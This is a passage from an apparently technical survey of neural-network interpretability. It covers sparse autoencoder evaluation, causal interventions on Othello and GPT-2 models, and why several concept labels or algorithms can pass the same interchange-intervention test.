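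*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not best either. Features with directions similar to a trained probe's steer about as well, perhaps because training has split one concept among them.

All three studies narrow the gap by adding information about the concept or its effects after the autoencoder is trained. This supports a weaker version of Peng and colleagues' claim, that sparse autoencoders can be competitive on known concepts but much of the improvement comes from information the labelled methods had from the start.

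### Matching features to human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether autoencoders recover the concepts that people annotate, rather than whether the features are useful. They used two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, with bird attributes and everyday objects as the concepts. Since one concept may be split among several features, they allowed up to three features per concept and counted it as present if any of them was active. They subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder, because a larger dictionary matches more concepts by chance.

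Combinations of features matched the annotations better than single features did, but every autoencoder design scored well below a linear probe trained on the same image representations. The probe had the advantage of being trained on the annotations, as probes usually do. Even so, the representations contained the information, and the autoencoders isolated only part of it.

A match could also rest on a coincidence, such as a background that often appears with a certain bird. The researchers therefore used an image generator to edit one attribute at a time, for instance turning a plain belly into a striped one. The features matched to "striped" should then switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off:

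score = average change in the added concept − average change in the removed concept

If the "striped" features switch on in 60% of the pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 40%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.

For TopK autoencoders, larger dictionaries matched the bird annotations better up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A dictionary can therefore match the annotations better while its features track the attribute less well. The edits test only what activates a feature, not whether a model uses it.

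Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare the directions themselves. They ask whether a few autoencoder directions, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to the direction that a concept bottleneck model learned from labels. For example, if the autoencoder directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), adding 0.6 of the first to 0.8 of the second gives the labelled direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), but they can't produce (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which would require a negative amount of the first.

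Rocchi and colleagues call the labelled directions a partial reference. A good dictionary should contain them along with much else, and the labels reflect human choices that may not suit the network. This seems a sensible way to use given concepts because it doesn't penalise an autoencoder for finding more than the annotators listed, though it also means that a perfect score leaves most of the dictionary unexamined.

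### Can the benchmarks tell good dictionaries from bad ones?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be meaningful.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
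|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, changing the chosen attribute | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation removes the features tied to one class and checks that only the probe for that class gets worse. When the test removes 50 features, the smallest difference in score it can reliably detect is nearly as large as the score itself. Removing 500 features creates a worse problem, because autoencoders then score lower the longer they train. Scores on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether removing features can rid a biased probe of its bias, also fall as training continues. Chanin advises against using either test.

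The remaining tests are poor at detecting small differences. When four variants of one design were each trained from three random seeds, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven assess how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations, which is not direct evidence about concepts. On several other measures, the best-scoring variant changed with the seed.

The most reliable test of concepts was the one built from Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, which makes their negative result harder to dismiss. The audit weakens claims that a new kind of autoencoder has improved on the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The audit does not cover AxBench, but the detection gap there, about 0.25, is far larger than the seed noise in most of these tests.

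### What predicts clicks on a headline

Hypothesis generation is Peng and colleagues' main example of a task whose output is a concept. The input is a collection of texts with a number or category attached to each, such as news headlines with their engagement or speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. Movva and colleagues (2025) look for concepts that predict the outcome, in three steps:

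1. Run each text through an embedding model, and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature, and treat the description as a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement".

The dictionaries contain some quite specific concepts. One feature for speeches represents criticism of Congress for inaction, and another represents people named Katie or Kathryn.

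Labelled probes can't be used for this task, so the autoencoder was compared with other search methods, including selecting directly from the embeddings, asking a language model for hypotheses, sorting texts into topics, and counting short phrases. The autoencoder produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these methods, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The comparison is fair and supports the second half of the argument, though Movva is also a lead author of the paper that makes that argument.

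Checking such a hypothesis doesn't require a prior label. Once it is in words, a person or a language model can mark which headlines are about protests, and anyone can test whether those headlines got more engagement. This test relies on the new annotations instead of the autoencoder, so it would include protest headlines that the autoencoder's feature missed. A feature that missed half of them could therefore still suggest a useful hypothesis, but it would be a bad detector. This helps explain why the same features can do well at one task and badly at another.

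The check does not show that protests cause the engagement, since headlines about protests may also describe bigger news. It also does not test whether "protests" is the right label for the feature, because a wrong label would pass if it happened to name a concept that predicts engagement. The result is therefore a finding about headlines, and the embedding model was only a tool for reaching it.

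Other researchers have used the same method to study language models without examining their internals. Peng and colleagues cite work that compared two sizes of the model OLMo2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings correctly in historical texts. Another study looked for features that predict which of two answers people prefer, and found that people often preferred toxic answers in the data used to train chatbots.

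### Finding faults in a dataset

Two of Kantamneni and colleagues' findings fall between the given and discovered categories, because the task had a known concept but they discovered a fault in the data.

One dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The researchers found a feature that activates on ungrammatical text, and when it activated on a sentence labelled "grammatical", the label often seemed to be wrong. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label in 25% of cases. Training a logistic regression on the original labels gave it no advantage on the mislabelled sentences, where the single feature was considerably more accurate.

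The other dataset contains texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that responds mainly to full stops distinguished them with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well using only the last character.

In both cases, the researchers found the fault with the autoencoder first and later found it with an ordinary classifier too. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA, and when they ran the classifier for ChatGPT texts on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation. The autoencoder was more convenient because its features came with published descriptions and examples, and because it has many separate features to inspect rather than a classifier's single direction. This does not show that only an unlabelled method could have found the faults.

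A method can also combine the two approaches on purpose. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* starts with broad given concepts, such as "contains vegetables", and trains a network to represent each one as a list of numbers. It then trains sparse autoencoders on those lists, separately for images where the network predicts that the concept is present or absent, and treats each resulting feature as a possible sub-concept, such as "contains onions". An expert interprets each sub-concept by looking at its strongest examples. Starting with a broad label narrows the search, and people don't have to annotate each vegetable separately.

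### A rhyme planned in advance

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, looked for unknown concepts inside a language model while it wrote a couplet:

*He saw a carrot and had to grab it,*
*His hunger was like a starving rabbit.*

Researchers examined whether a model writing a couplet chooses the rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line or earlier. They used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into features, then looked at which features were active just after the first line. One represented words that rhyme with "it", and another represented "rabbit". The model seemed to have selected the last word before starting the second line.

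The researchers had a question but no list of answers to test. Peng and colleagues stress that the features' precision mattered. A "rabbit" feature that activated on every animal could not have shown whether the model had settled on a particular rhyme. The same study found that the model adds 36 and 59 using one feature for sums that end in 5 and another for adding roughly 40 and 50, which together give 95. Few people would have listed those two features as candidate concepts.

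The word "carrot" might have activated the "rabbit" feature by association, without any plan. To test this, the researchers suppressed the feature before the second line, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit", which also rhymes. The feature therefore influences a word several words later. A single couplet is not enough to determine how often the model plans like this, and researchers using this method cannot see features that the dictionary lacks.

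### Chess concepts without names

For a stricter test of unknown concepts, researchers need a domain in which a network knows more than people do. Schut and colleagues (2023) chose AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. During its search, AlphaZero considers a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a sparse direction, v, in its activations such that

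v · (activation in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activation in the rejected line)

for many pairs of lines. This resembles the way a concept activation vector separates two sets of examples, but the program's own preferences take the place of human labels.

Such a direction might mean nothing, so the researchers tested each one by training a weaker version of the network on positions that exemplify it. They kept the direction only if the weaker network then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games to remove concepts that people already use.

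Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen for the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and attempted new ones. All four did better afterwards. They received no names or definitions for the concepts, so the experiment tested whether a concept can be passed on without a label.

Only four grandmasters took part and all of them had the lessons, so there was no untaught group to compare them with. Some of their improvement could therefore come from practice, or from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. Better moves also don't show that a grandmaster learned the same concept that the direction represents, since two players might learn different things from the same positions and both improve.

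### Coining a word

Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that existing words may not fit a language model's concepts, and that people should coin words for them. Their method adds a new word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, using example answers that show the concept. A user can then put the word in a prompt like any other.

The researchers showed that new words can control the length of a model's answers, flattery, and some of the concepts in AxBench. They also asked the model what a new word meant, then tested its explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. Some explanations that worked contained words that seem unrelated to the concept to a human reader, so a phrase can work as a label for the model without being useful to people.

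The check tests whether the word and its explanation have similar effects on the answers. Any phrase with the right effect passes, whatever it means to the reader. The researchers also chose the concepts and the training examples, so most of these experiments act on known concepts under Peng and colleagues' division. Someone coining a word for an unknown concept would first need to find examples of it, which requires a method such as the one used on AlphaZero.

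## What an intervention shows about a label

In many of the results so far, researchers changed a unit and the output changed as the unit's label predicted. This is mainly evidence about the unit. How strongly it also supports the label depends on what the researchers changed, what they measured, and which other labels would have predicted the same result.

### Removing, swapping and pushing

Researchers can remove a unit by setting its value to zero or to its average. They can also swap in its value from another input, or push it up or down by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. These interventions can give different answers about the same unit. Suppose units a and b are both on for harmful requests and both off for harmless ones:

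| How the model decides | Remove a on a harmful request | Turn a on for a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if a or b is on | still refuses | refuses |
| Refuse only if both are on | complies | still complies |

In the first model, unit a is sufficient for refusal but not necessary, because b alone can also produce it. In the second, a is necessary but not sufficient. A successful removal is therefore evidence that a unit matters on the tested inputs, and a successful push is evidence that it can produce the behaviour.

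A swap removes the old value and supplies a new one, so its result can depend on the direction, and researchers need to try both. In the first model, moving a's value from a harmful request into a harmless one causes a refusal, but the reverse swap changes nothing.

None of these results shows that a unit affects only what its label names. Removing a unit might stop refusals because the model no longer writes coherent sentences. To rule this out, researchers also have to measure outputs that should stay the same, as the RAVEL benchmark does.

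### The causal ladder

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one step does not justify a claim on the next. Their main example is refusal, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests despite its training.

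| Step | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the result holds for new jailbreaks |
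| Counterfactual | On one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal in that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Counterfactual questions are usually hard to answer because, for example, a doctor can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. Networks are easier to study because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one value changed. But they still have to decide what else to hold fixed, including whether to let the change affect later layers.

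In a pilot study, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. Much of this is due to verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use more loosely than others. Joshi and colleagues recommend describing a successful intervention as finding a control handle, because the claim that the model represents the concept needs further evidence, such as transfer to new kinds of text.

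A researcher can show beyond doubt that changing a unit changes the output and still give the unit the wrong name. The clearest example is a small network that plays a board game.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

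Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next legal move in a game, using only lists of moves, such as "C5", from 20 million random games. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but probes that were small neural networks were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time.

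The labels "black" and "white" then passed a demanding causal test. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the intervention, the average would have been 2.68.

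Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same model by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was enough, and they could flip a disc just by adding a direction to the activations.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy across layers | Errors after flipping a disc |
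|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% | not tested |
| Small neural network | black, white, empty | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 0.10 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reaches 99.5% accuracy. The difference between 0.12 and 0.10 errors is too small to favour either pair of labels, so both pairs pass the intervention test.

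For example, suppose black opens at C5, which leaves black discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5 and a white disc on E4. White moves next, so editing the activations to change the disc on D4 from black to white is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine". Both labels therefore predict the same new set of legal moves.

Now suppose white replies at C6, which turns D5 white. It is black's turn, and the disc on D4 is still black. The same push as before should turn D4 white if it means "white", but should change nothing if it means "mine", because D4 already belongs to the player about to move.

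| Legal moves | White to move, after C5 | Black to move, after C5 and C6 |
|---|---|---|
| On the real board | C4, C6, E6 | C7, D6, E3, F4 |
| If the push on D4 means "white" | B6, C6, D6, E6, F6 | C3, C7, E3 |
| If the push on D4 means "mine" | B6, C6, D6, E6, F6 | C7, D6, E3, F4 |

An intervention separates two labels only on cases where they predict different outputs. Testing more positions with white to move would never separate these two labels. Positions with black to move separate them only if the researchers reuse the same change to the activations. Li and colleagues could use their probe to compute a new change for each position, so they could turn a disc white by making it "mine" on white's turns and "yours" on black's.

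In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda speculates that their probe worked this way, by combining whose turn it is with whose disc is on the square. He also trained separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns. Each was nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites. We would expect this if the model stores "mine" and "yours", because the direction that separates black from white would then reverse after every move. This reversal also explains why a single linear probe for black and white fails.

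The later intervention is also better evidence for "mine" than its error rate suggests. Nanda and colleagues used the same direction for "mine" whichever player was about to move. If that direction had represented one colour, the intervention should have failed on about half the turns, assuming their 1,000 test positions included both players' moves. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A model that plays both sides can use the same rule for both if it represents pieces relative to the player to move, even though colour seems the natural description to someone looking at a board.

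The labels "mine" and "yours" may also be incomplete. The same researchers found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting that direction for one of those discs, as if the move had not captured the disc, left 0.486 errors, compared with 1.686 without the intervention. For these discs, undoing "flipped" and pushing towards "mine" should produce the same board, so telling the two apart would require testing other discs.

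The model also seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves. Late in the game, its activations often indicated the right moves before the layer where the probes could first read the whole board correctly. Changing the board representation still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988. The intervention shows that the board representation can determine the moves, but not that the model always relies on it.

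Versions of the board representation seem to occur in more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

A swap can also produce the predicted output by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number, x, from its input to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

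h1 = x  h2 = 0  h3 = x
output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but dormant, since it is always zero.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden layers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But we also get 5 if we leave h3 alone and swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, (0.71, 0.71, 0). Because the inputs differ in h1, this swap also changes h2. The hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction would score 100% on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), even though neither of its neurons normally affects the output.

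Large models can have many directions that don't affect a layer's output. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space must be disconnected from the output.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on sentences in which John gives Mary something and GPT-2 correctly predicts her name. The model uses the order of the names to make this prediction, but earlier work had found that the feed-forward layer they studied contributes almost nothing to that process. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name order in that layer and another in the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer adds to. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and repeated the swap.

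| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

At 100%, the model has no preference between the names on average. The first two rows are the most suspicious because swapping the entire feed-forward layer slightly strengthens the correct answer, yet swapping one direction within it removes almost half the preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminates most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect.

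In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the test and the evidence. They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions too, so a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part. To show that the test can reject a good direction, they apply it to h3 in the copying network. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this shorter direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

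However, the shortened direction in this calculation has a length of about 0.45, whereas both papers define a swap using a direction of length one. With the length corrected, the hidden layer becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so h3 passes. Correcting the length closes the gap in this network, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the gap larger. The dormant direction also passes the corrected test. This network is too simple to show whether the test works, because it has only one output, and removing the disconnected part of any direction that affects that output leaves the same line.

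It is also hard to tell from the network itself which direction is genuine. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we describe its hidden layer with rotated axes, the dormant direction takes the role of h3. They argue that this ambiguity matters less in GPT-2, where a similar change of axes would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

The reply is more convincing about the experiments. Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of 4.2% to mean that the method found nothing, since GPT-2 answers 91.6% of these sentences correctly. They also point out that a large fall in preference need not change any answer. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the model still chooses the same name. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so three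 parts with effects this large could together reverse it.

They also reported the effect for facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues object that each direction came from a single pair of facts. A direction trained to turn one answer into another may just insert the second answer, and only tests on other facts can show whether it does more.

Requiring a high IIA on new examples is useful, since it would have ruled out the feed-forward direction in GPT-2. But it is not sufficient, because the dormant direction in the copying network has a perfect score on every input. Swapping the whole layer is a useful extra check. If that has no effect but swapping one direction within the layer has a large effect, the one-direction swap may be acting through a pathway that is normally inactive.

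### Values the network never produces

Pushing a unit far enough gives it a value that no input produces. The output may then show how the network breaks down instead of what the unit normally does. For example, Arad and colleagues amplified a feature until the model just repeated "school". Even successful edits can depend on the strength of the push. In his first Othello experiments, Nanda reversed a disc's value and multiplied it by a factor between 0 and 16, and the choice of factor mattered a fair amount.

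An interchange intervention that replaces one direction can create a combination of values that no input produces, even though the values it swaps in come from real inputs. In the copying network, the swap along the dormant direction sets h2 to 2, although h2 is normally always zero. Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2, where the swap moved the feed-forward layer's output outside its normal distribution.

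An unusual combination can make a test better in one respect. Half of Li and colleagues' test cases were Othello boards that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have memorised which moves go with them. It averaged only 0.06 errors on these boards after the intervention, compared with 2.59 without it.

The test works because a board has legal moves even if no game could lead to it, so a clear prediction still follows from the label. If a "positive sentiment" unit is set to ten times the highest value any review produces, no clear prediction follows from its label, and almost any response could be made to fit. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the unit's normal range and trying several strengths within it.

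### Effects that the label does not mention

A unit can respond to a single concept but affect several. Suppose a sparse-autoencoder feature is active only on French text, and its direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Later layers read the language from the first neuron and the formality of the text from the second. Raising the feature by 5 adds 3 to the language signal and 4 to the formality signal.

Every passage that activates this feature supports the label "French". Steering with the feature also makes the model write more French, so the label passes the causal test unless someone also measures formality. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that a single steering direction may combine several concepts, and they cite 2025 work by Mueller and colleagues on how such entanglement limits interventions on single features. They also cite Miller and colleagues (2026), who reduced interference between features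 by encouraging their directions to be at right angles.

Additional effects don't always count against a label, though. When we changed D4 from "yours" to "mine" on white's turn, one legal move disappeared and three new ones appeared. All four changes follow from the label and the rules of Othello. If the intervention had also changed the model's representation of a distant corner, that would have been evidence of entanglement.

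In a language model, it is much harder to say which effects follow from a label. Text written in French might reasonably mention French cities more often, and perhaps it should be more formal too. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which effects they expect from each label. They can detect side effects only in the outputs they measure, so a finding that a unit affects nothing else applies only to those outputs.

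### When an intervention has no effect

If removing a unit changes nothing, the unit may still be part of how the network normally produces its answer. In the example with two units, removing unit a had no effect in the first model because unit b was also on. Backup components that are normally idle can also take over when another component is removed. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that found such components in language models.

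Li and colleagues saw a model undo their changes. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 in the fifth layer's representation, and the next layer flipped it back. When they repeated the change in later layers, it eventually persisted. This is why they edited several layers in succession instead of one. Nanda and colleagues also found that their intervention worked only if they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use unaltered information from earlier ones, or that the model may repair its own computation.

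A model's training may encourage this. The Othello model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network's activations and so rewards it for keeping spare copies of information. Nanda found some suggestive evidence of such redundancy. The final feed-forward layer had been lowering the score of one move, and when he changed an earlier activation, the layer lowered it less.

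An intervention without an effect shows only that the output stayed the same when the rest of the network could still adjust. To learn more, researchers can measure the change in the next layer, hold later components at their original values, or remove several candidates together.

These precautions matter even when a label predicts no change. In the Othello position with black to move, "mine" predicts that the push on D4 will leave the legal moves unchanged. But the moves would also stay the same if the push meant "white" and the next layer restored the original disc. To rule this out, we can apply the corresponding push to D5, which is white. If the push means "mine", D5 should turn black, which makes D6 illegal and adds B7 and F3 to the legal moves. If it means "white", nothing should change. The two pushes together are a much better test than either alone, because each label predicts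 a change where the other predicts none.

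## Why several labels can pass the same causal test

In Othello, researchers can distinguish "white" from "mine" by testing positions where the two labels predict different legal moves. Some other pairs of labels predict the same result for every possible swap, so swaps can't distinguish them. The result of a swap depends on both the network and the alignment map, and researchers choose which maps to allow. If they allow enough maps, the same activations can support very different labels.

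### A comparison or the final answer

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example based on the equality task, where the answer is "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The usual causal model has two variables, B1 and B2, which record whether the first and second pairs match. In another causal model, D1 records the same thing as B1, but D2 holds the final answer, which the output copies. No variable in this second model records whether the second pair matches on its own.

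However, we can still work out B2, because it is true exactly when D1 and D2 agree:

| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 (final answer) | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | true | true | true | true |
| equal | different | true | false | true | false |
| different | equal | false | false | false | true |
| different | different | false | true | false | false |

Each row has a unique pair of D1 and D2 values and a unique pair of B1 and B2 values, so we can translate either pair into the other without losing information.

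An intervention on B1 and B2 can also be translated into one on D1 and D2. For the input (5, 5, 2, 7), D1 is true and D2 is false. Suppose we want to make B1 false and keep B2 false. According to the last row, we have to set D1 to false and D2 to true. The output copies D2, so it becomes "true", as the model with B1 and B2 predicts. If we changed only D1, the output would stay "false".

A network could store D1 in one neuron and the final answer in another. With this translation as its alignment map, the network would score 100% on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the labels "first pair equal" and "second pair equal". Geiger, Harding and Icard doubt we would want to explain the network's success by saying it represents whether the second pair matches. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not determine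 where in a network each variable is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map is not unique even for a fixed network and causal model.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that this problem is far more general. Their theorem needs five conditions:

1. Someone could list all the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
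2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task has an alignment map with which every swap gives the predicted answer.

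The hand-built equality network doesn't meet the second condition. The inputs (5, 5, 2, 7) and (3, 3, 2, 7) both produce the hidden layer (0, 0, 0, 5), so no map can recover the first number from that layer. Larger networks probably do keep this information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely meet the condition when their weights are still random. They also compared the activations of 1.28 million inputs in a trained equality network and found no two alike.

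The proof builds a map that gives every activation a code in which each number alone identifies the whole input. This doesn't require searching for the variables. Suppose (5, 5, 2, 7) gets the code (0.31, 0.64), (3, 1, 4, 4) gets (0.72, 0.18), and no other input's code contains any of these numbers. If the first number in the code plays the role of B1, then 0.72 means "unequal", because we can look up its input, (3, 1, 4, 4), and see that 3 and 1 differ.

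Now we swap the first number in the code for (3, 1, 4, 4) into the code for (5, 5, 2, 7). No input produces the result, (0.72, 0.64), but it identifies both inputs, so we know that the causal model predicts "true". The map only has to translate this combination back into some activation for which the network answers "true", and the third condition guarantees that there is one. Slightly different activations give the same answer, so there are always enough unused activations for all the combinations.

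We could make B1 stand for something else, such as the first number in the input, by keeping the same codes and changing only the predicted answers. The map is essentially a giant lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so its perfect score is no evidence about how the network computes. However, the theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone can find it by training or that a trained map would work on new inputs.

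### High scores for untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search but replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space as well as rotate it.

They started with networks trained on the equality task. With rotations, the score for the two comparisons fell in the third layer, as in the original experiments. With the flexible map, the score was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer seemed to show where the network stores the comparisons. In a network with random weights, their most flexible map still scored over 80% on swaps that were not used to train the map.

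They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which, for example, John gives Mary something and the model has to predict her name. The causal model's only variable was the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learn to complete these sentences correctly, but flexible maps aligned the causal model almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, whereas an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. The researchers repeated the experiment with versions of this model trained from five other random seeds and failed to align one of them, probably because they had trained the map poorly.

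A network can score this well on a task it cannot do because IIA counts only the answers after swaps, when the map can insert the right one. The theorem does require the network to solve the task, because the map cannot change an answer without a swap.

However, one causal model for the equality task failed the test with every kind of map. Its variable copies the first object, and its score stayed around 50%, which is chance. The network seems to meet the theorem's conditions, so a perfect map should exist. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those same swaps. When they used 1.28 million swaps, it never exceeded 55%, even on its training swaps. They concluded that the map was probably too small to memorise so many.

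The network also makes this map harder to learn, because it moves inputs with the same two comparison results close together. Among the raw inputs, the closest pair with different results was about twice as far apart as the closest pair with the same results. By the third layer, the ratio was about 45. The identity of the first object survives only in tiny differences between activations. The failure therefore reflects both a limit of the map and a property of the network, which keeps little trace of details that aren't needed for the answer.

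### Rival explanations of a tiny network

Rival explanations can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and answer "true" if either holds.

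The researchers started with two candidate algorithms and tested every group of neurons as a possible location for each variable. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, each in more than one location. The researchers also started from the network, looking for parts that compute XOR on their own and then for logic gates that match the neurons' activations. Many different parts computed XOR without error, and several sets of gates matched the activations in each one.

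Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If one algorithm fits in two places, the concept may be right but we don't know which unit to attach it to, whereas if two different algorithms fit, the concept itself is in doubt. XOR is an extreme case because it has only four inputs, which allow few swaps that could tell explanations apart.

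### Two accounts of group multiplication

Researchers have also unintentionally arrived at different explanations of similar networks. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In several studies, researchers trained small networks to predict the result of combining any two operations in a group.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concludes that these networks use matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Each operation has a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The researchers found entries of the two inputs' matrices in the network's first layer and entries of the product's matrix later in the network. For addition on a clock face, the matrices are rotations, so this account includes the Fourier method that an earlier study found.

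*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead describes a circuit based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides the operations. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to position 3 form a coset. The researchers supported their account with causal experiments, including interchange interventions.

A single neuron can fit both descriptions. We can write each rearrangement as a five-by-five matrix whose entry in row 3, column 1 is 1 if the rearrangement moves object 1 to position 3, and 0 otherwise. A neuron that stores this entry has the value 1 for the 24 rearrangements in the coset and 0 for the other 96. So "matrix entry" and "membership of a coset" are both correct labels, and no swap could give evidence for one over the other.

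*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) aims to unify the two accounts. It shows that the coset pattern is enough for perfect accuracy if several further conditions hold, and notes that the earlier study had not examined how far the networks meet those conditions. The coset account had therefore passed causal tests before anyone had checked whether it fully explained the correct answers. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) instead analyses mathematically what a two-layer network learns when it trains on every pair of operations.

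### Allowing only linear maps

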